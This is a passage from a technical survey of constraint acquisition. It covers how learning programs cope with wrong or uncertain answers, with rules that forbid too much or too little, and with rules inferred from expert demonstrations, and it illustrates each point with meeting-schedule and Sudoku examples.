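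The false "no" in the second row comes right after the person accepts (1,2,3). The program concludes that at least one of A < B, A < C and A ≠ C must be a rule, although none of them is. The person then correctly accepts (3,1,2), so the program deletes A < B and A < C and adopts A ≠ C. All its later questions obey this false rule, so it never again shows the person a schedule in which A and C share a slot.

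In the third row, the program learns the false rule from a correct answer. The person first accepts (1,3,2), overlooking that B comes after C, so the program deletes B < C. It then asks about (3,4,2), and the person correctly says no because B again comes after C. Since B < C has been deleted, the only undecided candidate that (3,4,2) violates is A < C, and the program adopts it.

QuAcq2 can make similar mistakes while searching for a rule's variables. If the person says yes to a fragment that contains the whole problem, QuAcq2 deletes the real rule and continues searching among unrelated variables.

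### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong when at least three of the answers are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

Over 8,645 questions, this still leaves about 74 wrong majorities. The chance of any wrong majority stays below 5% only if each one has at most about a six-in-a-million chance of being wrong. That requires asking each question 19 times, for a total of about 164,000 answers, which would take 456 hours at ten seconds each.

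The program can save more than half of this work by repeating each question only until "yes" or "no" leads by six answers. The leading answer is then wrong about once in 530,000 questions, and each question needs about 7.5 answers on average. The total is still about 65,000 answers.

These calculations fail if the person makes the same mistake every time. Someone who has forgotten that one colleague attends both A and B will accept (1,1,2) 19 times in a row. If 10% of questions produce a persistent mistake, repetition leaves the error rate at 10%. Asking about (3,3,4) instead might catch a misreading of the first schedule, but someone who has forgotten about the colleague will accept that schedule too. A second person who knows about the colleague could catch the mistake.

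### Letting people say "I don't know"

Some wrong answers are guesses by people who had to choose between yes and no. Tsouros, Stergiou and Bessiere therefore allowed a third answer, "I don't know", in *Omissions in Constraint Acquisition* (2020). They wrote two versions of MQuAcq-2, based on different assumptions about why people give this answer.

The simpler version, MQuAcq-2-OM1, treats each "I don't know" as a random event. It stores the example so as not to ask about it again, and moves on. With a fixed list of relations, the number of questions grows no faster than

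*m* log *n* + *b* + *l*

where *m*, *n* and *b* are the numbers of real constraints, variables and candidates, as before, and *l* is the number of "I don't know" answers. If the person is unsure about a particular rule, *l* can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because the program keeps producing new examples that raise the same doubt.

MQuAcq-2-OM2 assumes that each "I don't know" comes from a gap in the person's knowledge, and it looks for the gap much as FindScope looks for a broken rule. In the meeting example, the person might not know whether A and C can share a slot because a colleague decides that:

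1. The program shows (2,1,2), and the person doesn't know.
2. It hides C's slot, and the person says yes. C must therefore be part of the doubt.
3. It shows A and C without B, and the person again doesn't know. The doubt is about A and C.

The program identifies the uncertain constraint, moves it to a separate list and avoids violating it in later questions. With *u* uncertain constraints, the number of questions grows no faster than (*m* + *u*) log *n* + *b*.

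Tsouros, Stergiou and Bessiere tested both versions with simulated users. The table shows the average number of questions over five runs.

| Problem | MQuAcq-2, no "I don't know" answers | OM1, 20% random "I don't know" answers | OM2, gaps in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzle | 494 | 624 | 480 |
| Murder-mystery puzzle | 384 | 484 | 397 |
| Random network of 50 variables | 1,031 | 1,464 | 1,095 |
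| Radio frequencies | 1,157 | 1,391 | 1,273 |

When the simulated user had gaps in knowledge, OM1 did not finish within ten hours. The researchers then made it stop once more than 30% of the answers were "I don't know". On the radio-frequency problem, it had learned only 28 of the 125 constraints by that point. OM2 learned 119 and put 15 uncertain ones on its separate list.

Someone still has to decide what to do with that list. On the zebra puzzle, OM2 set aside 12 constraints, most of them real rules, so leaving them out would make the network too permissive. A cautious designer could enforce the uncertain constraints until someone who knows the answer removes them, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's household robot leaves unknown features unchanged.

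OM2 still needs every "yes" and "no" to be correct. It also needs the person's doubts to be consistent. If they answer "I don't know" about a whole example, they may answer "yes" or "I don't know" about part of it, but never "no". Allowing "I don't know" helps when people realize they are unsure, but not when they are confidently wrong.

### Checking the finished rules

Research on exact learning, in which a program must identify a target precisely by asking questions, also covers wrong answers. Tsouros and colleagues summarise a 1997 model by Dana Angluin and others in which up to a fixed number of answers to membership queries can be missing or wrong. The learner can still find the target because the teacher also corrects its finished proposals with counterexamples, which the model assumes are always right.

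Constraint acquisition lacks this safeguard because it is meant for people who cannot judge a finished network. The program can offer a weaker check by showing the user examples that the network permits. In the first row of the table of errors, the learned network permits 24 schedules, six of them unacceptable. Ten random schedules would include at least one of these six 94% of the time.

This check cannot reveal a false prohibition. The network in the second row permits only acceptable schedules, so the user would approve every sample. As with the travel budget, the program has to show an example that breaks only the suspect rule, such as (3,1,3). This takes one extra question for each rule it checks. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* combines such questions with confidence scores.

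### Learning from mislabelled examples

An organisation with thousands of old schedules may be able to tolerate wrong labels because it doesn't have to accept or reject a constraint on the basis of a single example. *Robust Constraint Acquisition by Sequential Analysis* (Prestwich, 2020) describes a program called SeqAcq that tests each candidate constraint separately. It goes through the labelled examples in random order and considers only those that violate the candidate. It rejects the candidate once *R* of these examples are labelled "acceptable". If it reaches *A* violating examples and fewer than *R* of them are labelled acceptable, it adopts the candidate as a rule.

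The test assumes that, in a collection with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable examples, about half of the examples that violate a false candidate are acceptable. With perfect labels, no acceptable example violates a real rule. If 10% of labels are wrong, about 10 of every 100 examples that violate a real rule will be labeled acceptable, compared with about 50 for a false candidate. A threshold between 10 and 50 can separate real rules from false candidates.

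Prestwich tried this on a 20 × 20 Latin square, a grid in which no number repeats in any row or column. SeqAcq received 10,000 examples and 239,400 candidate rules, of which 7,600 were real.

| Wrong labels | *A* | *R* | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1 | 5,718 |
| 1% | 50 | 4 to 10 | 7,600, all correct |
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 7,756 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 7,295 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 to 35 | 7,600, all correct |
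| 10% | 100 | 50 | 7,723 |

The right thresholds depend on the error rate. Prestwich knew the correct rules, so he could tell which thresholds worked, but a real user would have to estimate the error rate first.

The assumption about false candidates can also fail. In the meeting example, with 10% of labels wrong, about 28 of every 100 schedules that violate the false candidate "A later than B" would be labelled "acceptable". The number is low because most schedules that violate this candidate also break a real rule. A threshold of 35, which worked for the Latin square, would usually lead SeqAcq to adopt the false rule, but a threshold of 20 usually would not. *A statistical approach to learning constraints* (Prestwich and Wilson, 2024) acknowledges that the assumption behind this kind of test does not always hold, but argues that it is reasonable in practice.

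A related program, BayesAcq, uses all the examples to calculate a score for each candidate. Prestwich, Freuder and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier-based constraint acquisition*, derived it from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that spam filters also use. The score is

10 × log₁₀ [(*u* + 0.01) / (*a* + 0.01)]

where *u* and *a* are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable examples that violate the candidate. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A candidate that one unacceptable example and no acceptable ones violate scores about 20, the default threshold for adopting a rule. If two acceptable examples also violate it, the score falls to −3.

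The researchers deliberately mislabelled examples from a logic problem with 250 yes-or-no variables:

| Wrong labels | Scores of real rules | Highest score of other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 to 41 | 9 |
| 3% | 15 to 41 | 9 |
| 10% | 8 to 12 | 7 |
| 20% | No threshold separated them from the others | |

The fall in scores follows from the formula. With 10% of labels wrong, examples that violate a real rule are labelled unacceptable about nine times as often as acceptable, which gives the rule a score of about 9.5. At 20%, the ratio is four to one and the score is about 6, lower than some false candidates scored at 10%. More examples would reduce the chance variation in the scores but not raise the typical score of a real rule.

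BayesAcq and SeqAcq both need many unacceptable examples, which organisations may not have kept. *What Are the Rules?* (2024) presents URPILS, a program that learns from accepted examples even if some contain errors. It looks for the constraints that allow the shortest complete description of the data. It can therefore keep a constraint that a few examples violate, if that constraint shortens the description of the rest.

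### Active learning with an unreliable oracle

Tsouros, Berden and Guns write in *Machine Learning-Guided Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2026) that interactive methods still cannot handle wrong answers. Their programs already estimate how likely each candidate is to be a rule and use the estimates to choose questions. The researchers suggest that such estimates could also help a future program handle wrong answers. For example, a program that has learned that 35 of the 36 pairs of cells in a Sudoku row must differ could ask again about the remaining pair.

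Active clustering, a neighbouring field, already has a similar method for "equal" constraints. In active clustering, a program sorts items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki, 2026) introduced BACON, a program that estimates the groups and the oracle's error rate at the same time, without needing to know the number of groups in advance.

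BACON starts from the assumption that similar items tend to belong together. It then gives each possible grouping a weight that depends on the answers. If a grouping contradicts *k* of *q* answers and the error rate is ε, the answers multiply its weight by

εᵏ × (1 − ε)^(*q* − *k*)

At an error rate of 10%, each contradiction makes a grouping nine times less likely but never impossible.

The same formula could correct the first error in the meeting example. After the false "yes" to (1,1,2), the network that contains only B < C contradicts none of the four answers, and the correct network contradicts one. If both networks were equally likely at first, the wrong one is now nine times as likely as the correct one. A correct "no" to (2,2,3) makes them equally likely again, and a correct "no" to (3,3,4) makes the correct network nine times as likely as the wrong one. Because the program never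 rules out A ≠ B, these questions are still worth asking.

Patron and colleagues tested BACON on 16 datasets, including images, news articles and medical records, with simulated error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. BACON had the best average rank at every error rate and for every number of questions. On handwritten digits with 10% errors, its score for matching the true groups (1 is perfect) rose from 0.56 with no answers to 0.83 after 100. COBRAS, which treats every answer as correct, scored 0.45.

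BACON can also learn the error rate. In one run with 100 questions and 19 wrong answers, its estimate moved towards 19% after about 30 questions. Results were worse when the researchers fixed the rate at a wrong value. The program asks about each pair only once, because Patron and colleagues consider repeated answers from one oracle unlikely to be independent.

"Equal" constraints suit this approach particularly well because two of them can imply a third. If the oracle says that X equals Y and Y equals Z, but that X differs from Z, at least one answer is wrong. "Different" constraints rarely allow such checks. If X differs from Y and Y differs from Z, X and Z could be equal or different, unless there are only two possible values, in which case they must be equal.

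The calculations would also be much harder for a large constraint network. A program can easily weigh the 512 networks in the meeting example, but not the 2⁶⁴⁸⁰ possible networks in the Sudoku basis, so it would have to work with a sample. *Interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bayesian methods for learning preferences can be too slow for real-time use and require the designer to choose starting probabilities.

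### The errors are simulated

In these tests of noisy labels and answers, a program introduced the errors at random. None of the studies measured how often people answer membership queries wrongly or whether they repeat their mistakes. The 12 students in Mechqrane and Bessiere's Sudoku study did not have to spot the errors they explained. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data and Positive and Negative* notes that research on noisy data still lacks a clearly defined, realistic use.

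The mistakes people make probably depend on the question. To approve a complete Sudoku grid, a person has to check 27 rows, columns and squares, but a single repeated number is enough to reject it. False approvals are therefore likely to be more common than false rejections for large examples. They also do more harm, because a "yes" to a large example can delete many candidates at once. With small fragments, false rejections may be more common, since people may object to missing values. BACON's single error rate cannot represent this difference. Patron and colleagues also point out that people may make more mistakes about ambiguous pairs.

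### Disagreement and changes of mind

Two contradictory answers can both be correct. For example, a colleague of the person in the meeting example might have only one rule, that A comes before C, and would reject (2,1,2), which the first person accepts. If a program treats the two people as one oracle, its version space collapses or it discards one answer as a mistake.

Learning a separate network for each person avoids this problem. The first person accepts 18 schedules, the colleague accepts 24, and 8 suit both. If no schedule suited everyone, the program could at least show which rules conflict and whose they are. A majority vote would lose this information. If three of ten people need to attend both A and B, the other seven could vote to hold both meetings at the same time.

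*Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) proposes a system for collecting constraints from several people and machines. Its example is a business park with solar panels, batteries and chargers for electric cars. Physical limits, such as the capacity of a fuse, are hard constraints that the system must never break. Drivers' wishes are soft constraints, each with a priority, and the system may relax them.

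The system deals with conflicts in two stages:

1. It checks each wish against the hard constraints. If a driver asks for 90 kWh but the car's battery holds 60, the system finds the smallest set of constraints that explains the conflict. An assistant built on a language model then explains the problem and asks the driver to revise the request.
2. A scheduler tries to satisfy all the wishes together. Each driver's request for a full battery by four o'clock may be possible by itself, but there may not be enough power for everyone. The scheduler relaxes the wishes with the lowest priority, so one driver might get an 80% charge, and the assistant reports this to the driver.

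This design also lets people change their minds, because they can add or revise constraints at any time. Conacq could do something similar if it recorded who gave each answer and when. The order of the answers doesn't affect its result, so it could remove an outdated answer and recalculate the network from the rest.

The business-park system is a proposal, and neither the assistants nor the extension that handles preferences has been built yet. The paper leaves open how to compare priorities between groups. It also warns that people might misreport their wishes for strategic reasons, as when a driver claims to need the car earlier than they do. The first check would not catch this if the false request were physically possible. It would also miss a request that the language model had misinterpreted, as long as the result didn't conflict with any hard limit.

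### How preference models handle inconsistency

Preference models such as Bradley–Terry allow for people contradicting themselves and each other. Suppose 100 raters compare two schedules that are identical except that one double-books a colleague, and 90 raters prefer the one that doesn't. The model scores the better schedule ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. If one more rater mistakenly prefers the double-booking, the lead falls to 2.1. No single answer can delete a rule or leave the model unable to explain the answers, so developers can combine judgements from many people without first resolving every contradiction.

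However, the size of the lead depends on how careful the raters are. If they all want to avoid double-booking, the penalty for it is 2.2 points when they choose wrongly 10% of the time and 4.6 when they choose wrongly 1% of the time. With the less careful raters, the model would score a double-booked schedule higher if finishing early earned that schedule 2.5 points. SeqAcq, by contrast, can learn an absolute prohibition even if some labels are wrong.

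The model also does not distinguish mistakes from disagreement. The same 90 to 10 split could come from 100 people who each make occasional mistakes, or from 100 people if ten of them consistently want something different. An even split gives two schedules equal scores, whether the raters are indifferent or half strongly oppose one schedule and half the other.

Adding an explicit error rate to a preference model can separate careless choices from the strength of a preference. But with a single error rate for everyone, like BACON's, the model would still treat a consistent minority's answers as errors. To distinguish error from disagreement, a designer needs to know who gave each answer and may have to ask some people again. People often correct a slip when they see the example again. A person who repeats the answer may disagree with the others or may have misunderstood the question, and asking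 for their reason can help show which.

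## Learned rules that forbid too much or too little

A program can learn the wrong rules even if the person answers every question correctly. It may stretch a rule to cases the rule should not cover, so that the learned network is over-restrictive and forbids things the person would accept. Or it may stretch a permission to cases nobody has judged, so that the network is over-permissive and allows things the person would reject. "Over-generalisation" can mean either mistake.

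Researchers measure these mistakes with recall, the share of acceptable outcomes that the learned network permits, and precision, the share of permitted outcomes that are acceptable. In the earlier meeting example, A and B may not share a slot and B must come before C. Suppose the program stops after the person accepts (1,2,3), with six candidate constraints still undecided. Enforcing all six and enforcing none are both consistent with that one answer. If the program enforces all six, the meetings must run in the order A, B, C. The network then permits only four of the 18 acceptable schedules, so precision is 100% but recall is 22%. If the program enforces none, the network permits all 64 possible schedules, so recall is 100% but precision is 28%.

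### A false rule about diagonals

When a program has only a few accepted examples, coincidences can look like rules. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* illustrates this with 4 × 4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Suppose a program sees only the first two of these grids:

| First accepted grid | Second accepted grid | Another valid grid |
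|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 4 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 4 | 2 1 4 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 2 | 4 3 2 1 |

The program correctly finds that no number repeats in a row, column or block. But the diagonal from the top left is 1, 4, 2, 3 in the first grid and 1, 4, 3, 2 in the second, so "no number repeats on this diagonal" fits the examples equally well. Sudoku has no such rule, and the same diagonal in the third grid, which is also valid, is 1, 4, 4, 1.

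Of the 288 valid 4 × 4 grids, only 48 have four different numbers on that diagonal, so the false rule would forbid five-sixths of them. The chance that two randomly chosen valid grids both fit the rule is one in 36, and for five grids, the chance is one in 7,776. More examples help, but a program that checks many possible patterns will still find some that hold by chance. The examples may also resemble one another, as when a school's old timetables are all small revisions of the same original.

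ModelSeeker relies on the user to spot such coincidences among the patterns it finds. A Sudoku player would probably recognise the diagonal rule as false, but in general people must judge rules instead of examples at this step.

### Testing each rule with a question

The same paper introduces a method called HCAR, which tests suspected rules by asking about examples:

1. It lists the patterns that hold in every accepted example, such as "all different", a limit on a sum, or a limit on how often a value occurs.
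2. A classifier trained on other problems estimates how likely each pattern is to be a real rule. It uses features such as the type of rule and whether the variables share a row. Its training data included near misses, such as real rules with one variable added or removed.
3. HCAR takes the least likely rule and searches for an example that breaks it but obeys all the other candidates from step 1. It asks the person whether this example is acceptable.
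4. If the answer is yes, HCAR rejects the rule. If the answer is no, it raises the rule's probability, and it adopts the rule at 90%.
5. When HCAR rejects a rule, it tries smaller versions that leave out the first, middle or last variable.
6. MQuAcq-2 then learns any remaining rules about pairs of variables.

A "no" in step 4 is only weak evidence for the rule being tested, because the example may also break a real rule that is not on the list. HCAR therefore uses Bayes' theorem with a cautious setting that multiplies the rule's odds by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, after each "no". If a rule starts with a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, one "no" raises its probability to 67%, and it takes six to pass 90%.

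Step 5 saves rules that are mostly right. Suppose four devices on one fuse may draw at most 20 amps together. A fifth device is on another circuit, but it drew so little in the accepted examples that the total for all five stayed below 20 amps, so HCAR infers a limit on all five. HCAR rejects that rule when the person accepts an example in which all five draw 23 amps and the four on the fuse draw 18. Leaving out the last variable then gives the correct rule and limit if the device on the other circuit is last on the list, but HCAR may miss the correct rule if that device is second.

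The researchers compared HCAR with a version that skips steps 2 to 5 and adopts every pattern. Both started from five accepted examples. The paper reports this setting twice, with different results, so some table entries have two figures.

| Problem | Patterns found | Real rules | Recall without testing | Questions without testing | Questions with HCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 49 | 27 | 82% | 450 | 808 or 858 |
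| Champions League groups | 27 | 19 | 71% or 26% | 61 | 251 |
| Exam timetable | 46 | 24 | 64% or 15% | 124 | 172 |
| Virtual machines on servers | 118 | 72 | 39% or 11% | 145 | 351 or 452 |
| Nurse roster | 68 | 21 | 33% or 24% | 189 | 275 or 423 |

HCAR reached 100% recall on all five problems. Precision was 100% with and without testing, so the untested networks failed only by forbidding too much. These figures are estimates from samples of 100 solutions, so a network that wrongly forbids 1% of acceptable solutions could still have scored 100%.

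More examples reduced the need for testing but did not always remove it. With up to 50 accepted examples, the version without testing reached 100% recall on three problems, but only 85% on the nurse roster and 70% on the virtual machines. HCAR also needed fewer questions with more examples. On the nurse roster, the number fell from 423 with five examples to 75 with 50.

The researchers also removed parts of HCAR one at a time and measured recall:

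| Version | Virtual machines | Nurse roster |
|---|---|---|
| Full HCAR | 100% | 100% |
| Every rule starts at 50% | 21% | 45% |
| No smaller versions of rejected rules | 52% | 58% |
| One question decides each rule | 48% | 36% |

The last row shows the danger of treating a single "no" as proof. HCAR also depended heavily on the classifier's estimates, which may limit it on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The classifier's training set contained Latin squares and several scheduling problems, so it had seen rules much like those in the tests. The result without smaller versions is puzzling, because dropping a false rule without replacing it should make a network more permissive, which would lower precision rather than recall.

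### False rules that protect each other

The diagonal example shows a gap in how HCAR chooses questions. If one diagonal of a valid 4 × 4 grid has four different numbers, so does the other. The two accepted grids therefore suggest two false rules, one for each diagonal.

To test the first rule, HCAR needs a grid that breaks it but obeys every other candidate, including the second diagonal rule. No such grid exists. HCAR treats a rule it cannot test this way as implied by the others and adopts it without asking a question. It then adopts the second diagonal rule for the same reason. The last phase doesn't recheck adopted rules, so the final network would forbid 240 of the 288 valid grids.

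This problem doesn't arise in the paper's example, which includes only one diagonal, and the full-size Sudoku tests show no sign of it. One remedy would be to show the person a grid that breaks both rules, such as the third grid in the table. If the person accepted it, the program could delete both rules at once, as Conacq does.

### When the true rule is missing from the basis

Suppose again that the person also refuses to hold meeting A in slot 4, a rule that the basis cannot express. This leaves 12 acceptable schedules.

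If the first example is (4,2,3), the person rejects it because of slot 4. QuAcq1 and QuAcq2 both hide C's slot and ask again, and the person still says no. From here the two programs behave differently:

- QuAcq1 shows A in slot 4 by itself. The person says no again, so the fault must lie with A alone. QuAcq1 finds no candidate about A alone and reports a collapse.
- QuAcq2 does not ask about A by itself. It assumes that some candidate explains every refusal, and no candidate concerns A alone. The only candidate about A and B that the example violates is "A before B", so QuAcq2 learns that.

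QuAcq2 later learns that B comes before C and finishes with a network that permits only four of the 12 acceptable schedules. Bessiere and colleagues describe some of QuAcq1's questions as redundant, which is correct when the basis contains every real rule. Here the basis is incomplete, and QuAcq1's extra question reveals this.

QuAcq1 also sometimes fails to notice a missing rule and returns a wrong network. The pseudocode in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* has only one other check that can trigger a collapse, which tests whether any complete example still satisfies all the learned rules.

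The same gap can make a network too permissive. If the program converges before trying slot 4, its network permits all six unacceptable schedules that put A in that slot.

### How large to make the basis

A designer can guard against missing rules by adding candidates, but the program then has more to eliminate. Belmecheri and colleagues describe an algorithm, FastCA, that tests candidates one by one, using only that candidate's variables. In the worst case it needs one question per candidate, or 29,700 for a 10 × 10 Latin square. They designed it for automated oracles, which can answer that many.

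Allowing rules about more variables adds a particularly large number of candidates. The 81 cells of a Sudoku grid form 3,240 pairs but 85,320 groups of three. Programs that eliminate many candidates with one answer are less affected. In the factory-scheduling tests in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, MQuAcq-2 asked 590 questions with 14,160 candidates and 5,456 questions with 542,850. There were 38 times as many candidates but only nine times as many questions, even though the second schedule also had more jobs and machines.

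A larger basis also gives a passive learner more chances to find coincidences. If a program may invent any rule it likes, one rule always fits: permit exactly the accepted examples and forbid everything else. Bessiere, Carbonnel and Himeur (2023), in *Learning Constraint Networks over Unknown Constraint Languages*, deal with this by looking for the simplest rules. Their program needs no basis. It chooses the network with the lowest value of

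*k* + *r*²

where *k* is the number of different relations and *r* is the largest number of variables in any rule. Six relations between pairs score 6 + 2² = 10, and one relation among three variables scores 1 + 3² = 10. The program breaks such ties in favour of fewer variables per rule.

Among equally simple networks, the program chooses the one with the most constraints, because a simple relation is unlikely to hold in many places by chance across a large set of examples. With only two Sudoku grids, this criterion would produce false constraints, because the program would apply "different" to every pair of cells that happened to differ in both grids, including pairs on the diagonals.

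ModelSeeker, by contrast, considers only regular groups of cells, such as rows and columns, because a list of every possible constraint would overwhelm the user. This excludes many coincidental patterns but also some real rules. In Jigsaw Sudoku, for example, the irregular shapes do not match any standard layout. A program that learned only the row and column rules would permit every 9 × 9 Latin square, including those that repeat a number within a shape.

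### Stopping too early

Even with a suitable basis, a program may converge prematurely, usually because the solver runs out of time while searching for the next question. The program then cannot determine whether any useful questions remain.

The type of mistake depends on what the program does with undecided candidates. QuAcq2 returns only the rules it has learned, so stopping early can make its network too permissive. But in its testing phase, HCAR adopts a candidate rule if the solver finds no suitable example within the time limit (five seconds in the experiments), so a slow search can make the network too restrictive.

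Tsouros, Berden and Guns compared two ways of generating questions for Jigsaw Sudoku, each with 16 combinations of settings. The older method repeatedly removes variables from the problem until the solver can find a question in time. It converged in only 32% of cases, while their own method, PQ-Gen, converged in every case. PQ-Gen considers only variables that still appear in an undecided candidate. The solver searches for a first useful question without a time limit, then uses whatever is left of the limit to look for a better one. The time limit therefore affects the quality of a question but cannot end the learning process.

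Stopping early does no harm if the learned network is already correct. On Sudoku, the basic version of QuAcq2 always ran out of time before proving convergence, but by then it had learned a correct network.

### Rules for problems of any size

The constraints in a learned network apply to particular variables, such as this year's lessons, which may not exist next year. Researchers have therefore tried to learn general models that produce the right constraints for each new instance. *On Learning Constraint Problems*, an early example, describes how to build one model from solutions and non-solutions of several related problems.

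Simonis presents a tool that does this in three steps. It finds the patterns in each instance, such as "every row has the same sum", keeps only those that occur in all the instances, and then looks for formulas that explain the numbers in them.

One of his test problems is to arrange *v* objects in groups of *k* so that every two objects appear together in exactly λ groups. With six objects, groups of three and λ = 2, the examples have ten groups, and each object belongs to five. Other instances have different numbers. By combining simple operations, the tool finds formulas that fit them all:

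number of groups = λ*v*(*v* − 1) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

groups per object = λ(*v* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

For the first instance, these formulas give 2 × 6 × 5 / (3 × 2) = 10 and 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. The tool can now generate the rules for a size that was not in its examples.

Simonis tested the tool on 15 problems with two to 20 instances each. The learned models classified every test case correctly, including cases of new sizes. But the tool could not generate rulers for new numbers of marks, because the examples limited each ruler to the shortest possible length and the tool could not find a formula that predicts that length. A model can also score perfectly on tests while missing a rule, as happened with the earlier chess puzzle.

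A second approach starts from the finished constraints of one problem instance. In *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to predict whether a given constraint belongs in the model. The classifier uses the constraint's relation and how its variables are arranged, such as whether they share a row. Their program, GenCon, replaces any number that matches one of the problem's parameters with the parameter's name. They trained GenCon on one instance at a time and tested it on nine others, for Sudoku, rulers, exam timetables and nurse rosters. With most types of classifier, it recovered nearly all the right constraints and added few wrong ones.

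The main difficulty came from parameters that happened to have the same value. Suppose a university has nine semesters' worth of courses and nine exam slots a day, and exams from the same semester must be on different days. The program learns a rule that divides the slots into blocks of nine, but it cannot tell from one instance whether nine is the number of semesters or the number of daily slots, so it may keep both versions. If the next timetable still has nine semesters but only six slots a day, slots 6 and 7 fall on different days. The version based on semesters still treats the first nine slots as one day, so it wrongly forbids two exams from the same semester in slots 6 and 7. A second training instance in which the two numbers differ would remove the ambiguity.

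Statistical learning also made GenCon tolerant of faulty input. Most of the classifiers worked well even when the researchers removed 20% of the constraints from the training instance. An older program, COUNT-CP, found no constraints for the new instances when only 5% were missing, because it recognises a pattern only if the pattern holds without exception.

### Unfamiliar situations

These methods work because the structure of the problem stays the same. A larger Sudoku grid still has rows, and a new exam timetable still has semesters and days. For rules about behaviour, it is often unclear which features of the old cases carry over to the new ones.

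Suppose an office assistant program learns that it may send suppliers invoices but not the payroll file. The rule behind the refusal could concern payroll, all personal data or all internal documents. Under the broadest version, the program might refuse to send a supplier delivery instructions, and under the narrowest, it might send a list of employees' home addresses. More examples about invoices and payroll will not show which version is right. The user has to judge cases on which the three versions differ, and someone has to think of those cases or give the program a way to generate them.

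A new situation can also contain a variable that the basis never included. If the assistant becomes able to publish files on the web, no learned rule covers publication, so the assistant may publish anything that its other rules don't protect. The designer could instead forbid every action that involves a new variable until a person approves it, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's household robot does with unknown features. The assistant would then refuse many harmless requests, a problem that also affects language models.

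A reward model handles an unfamiliar case by scoring it. Suppose raters compare schedules that all include a lunch break and finish between three and six o'clock, and the model learns to add a point for each hour saved. It has learned no penalty for skipping lunch, so it may give the top rank to a new schedule that skips lunch and finishes at two. A constraint network learned from the same schedules might also permit the new one, but wouldn't rank it above the others it permits. A program that searches for the reward model's highest score will seek out schedules that skip lunch.

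The constraint network is also easier to check for this kind of gap. A designer can list the variables in its rules and see that lunch is not among them. A single score looks the same whether it comes from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. Some reward learners, such as Myers and colleagues' driving program, track their uncertainty. But if none of the reward functions a program considers includes lunch, its uncertainty can be low even when it is wrong, just as QuAcq2 can converge on the wrong network when its basis lacks a rule.

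## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

The methods described so far need someone to label examples or answer questions. Often there is only a record of people doing a task well, such as the routes that experienced drivers take. This record has no rejected examples, and acceptable examples alone cannot confirm a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes up for the missing examples by assuming something about what the demonstrator, usually called the expert, was trying to achieve. For example, if a driver in a hurry never takes an obvious shortcut, the shortcut is probably closed to her.

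*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves an exact version of this idea. If an expert earns the most reward that the rules allow, any behaviour that would earn more from the same starting point must break a rule. Such behaviour therefore works like a rejected example in Conacq, because at least one of its steps is forbidden but we don't know which one.

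### Rewards with a limit on costs

Researchers usually describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total cost. The agent must maximize its average total reward while keeping its average total cost within the limit.

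For a delivery van, the reward might be −1 for every minute on the road, and the cost might be 1 for every minute in a pedestrian zone. With a limit of zero, the constraint is hard, and the van may never enter the zone. With a limit of 0.1, the constraint is soft, and the van could spend five minutes in the zone on one trip in a hundred, because the average cost per trip would be 0.05.

In the inverse problem, a program is given the reward and the expert's behaviour and has to infer the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most methods take the reward as given because many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. A program given neither could not determine which combination produced it.

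### Choosing constraints that make the demonstrations likely

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints under which the expert's behaviour would have been most probable. They assume that experts usually choose routes with high rewards but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a permitted route is

P(route) = e^*R*(route) / *Z*

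where *R* is the route's total reward and *Z* is the sum of e^*R* over all permitted routes. A forbidden route has probability zero. Forbidding routes that the expert never used reduces *Z*, which makes every remaining route more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

Suppose a robot crosses a grid of five columns and three rows, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Each move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally, and its reward is minus the distance it travels. There are nine possible routes. The bottom cell of the centre column is forbidden, but the program is not told this. It is given ten demonstrations, all of which pass through the middle cell of the centre column. Together, they use every cell the robot can reach in the second and fourth columns.

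| Cell in the centre column | Routes through it | Length of these routes | Probability with no constraint | Probability once the bottom cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4 | 4.0 to 5.7 | 52% | 0% |
| Middle | 4 | 4.8 | 44% | 90% |
| Top | 1 | 5.7 | 5% | 10% |

Only the bottom and top cells are candidates, because the demonstrations use all the others. Forbidding the bottom cell removes 52% of the probability, and forbidding the top cell removes 5%, so the program forbids the bottom cell. This raises the probability of each demonstrated route from 10.9% to 22.5% and makes the ten demonstrations together about 1,400 times as probable.

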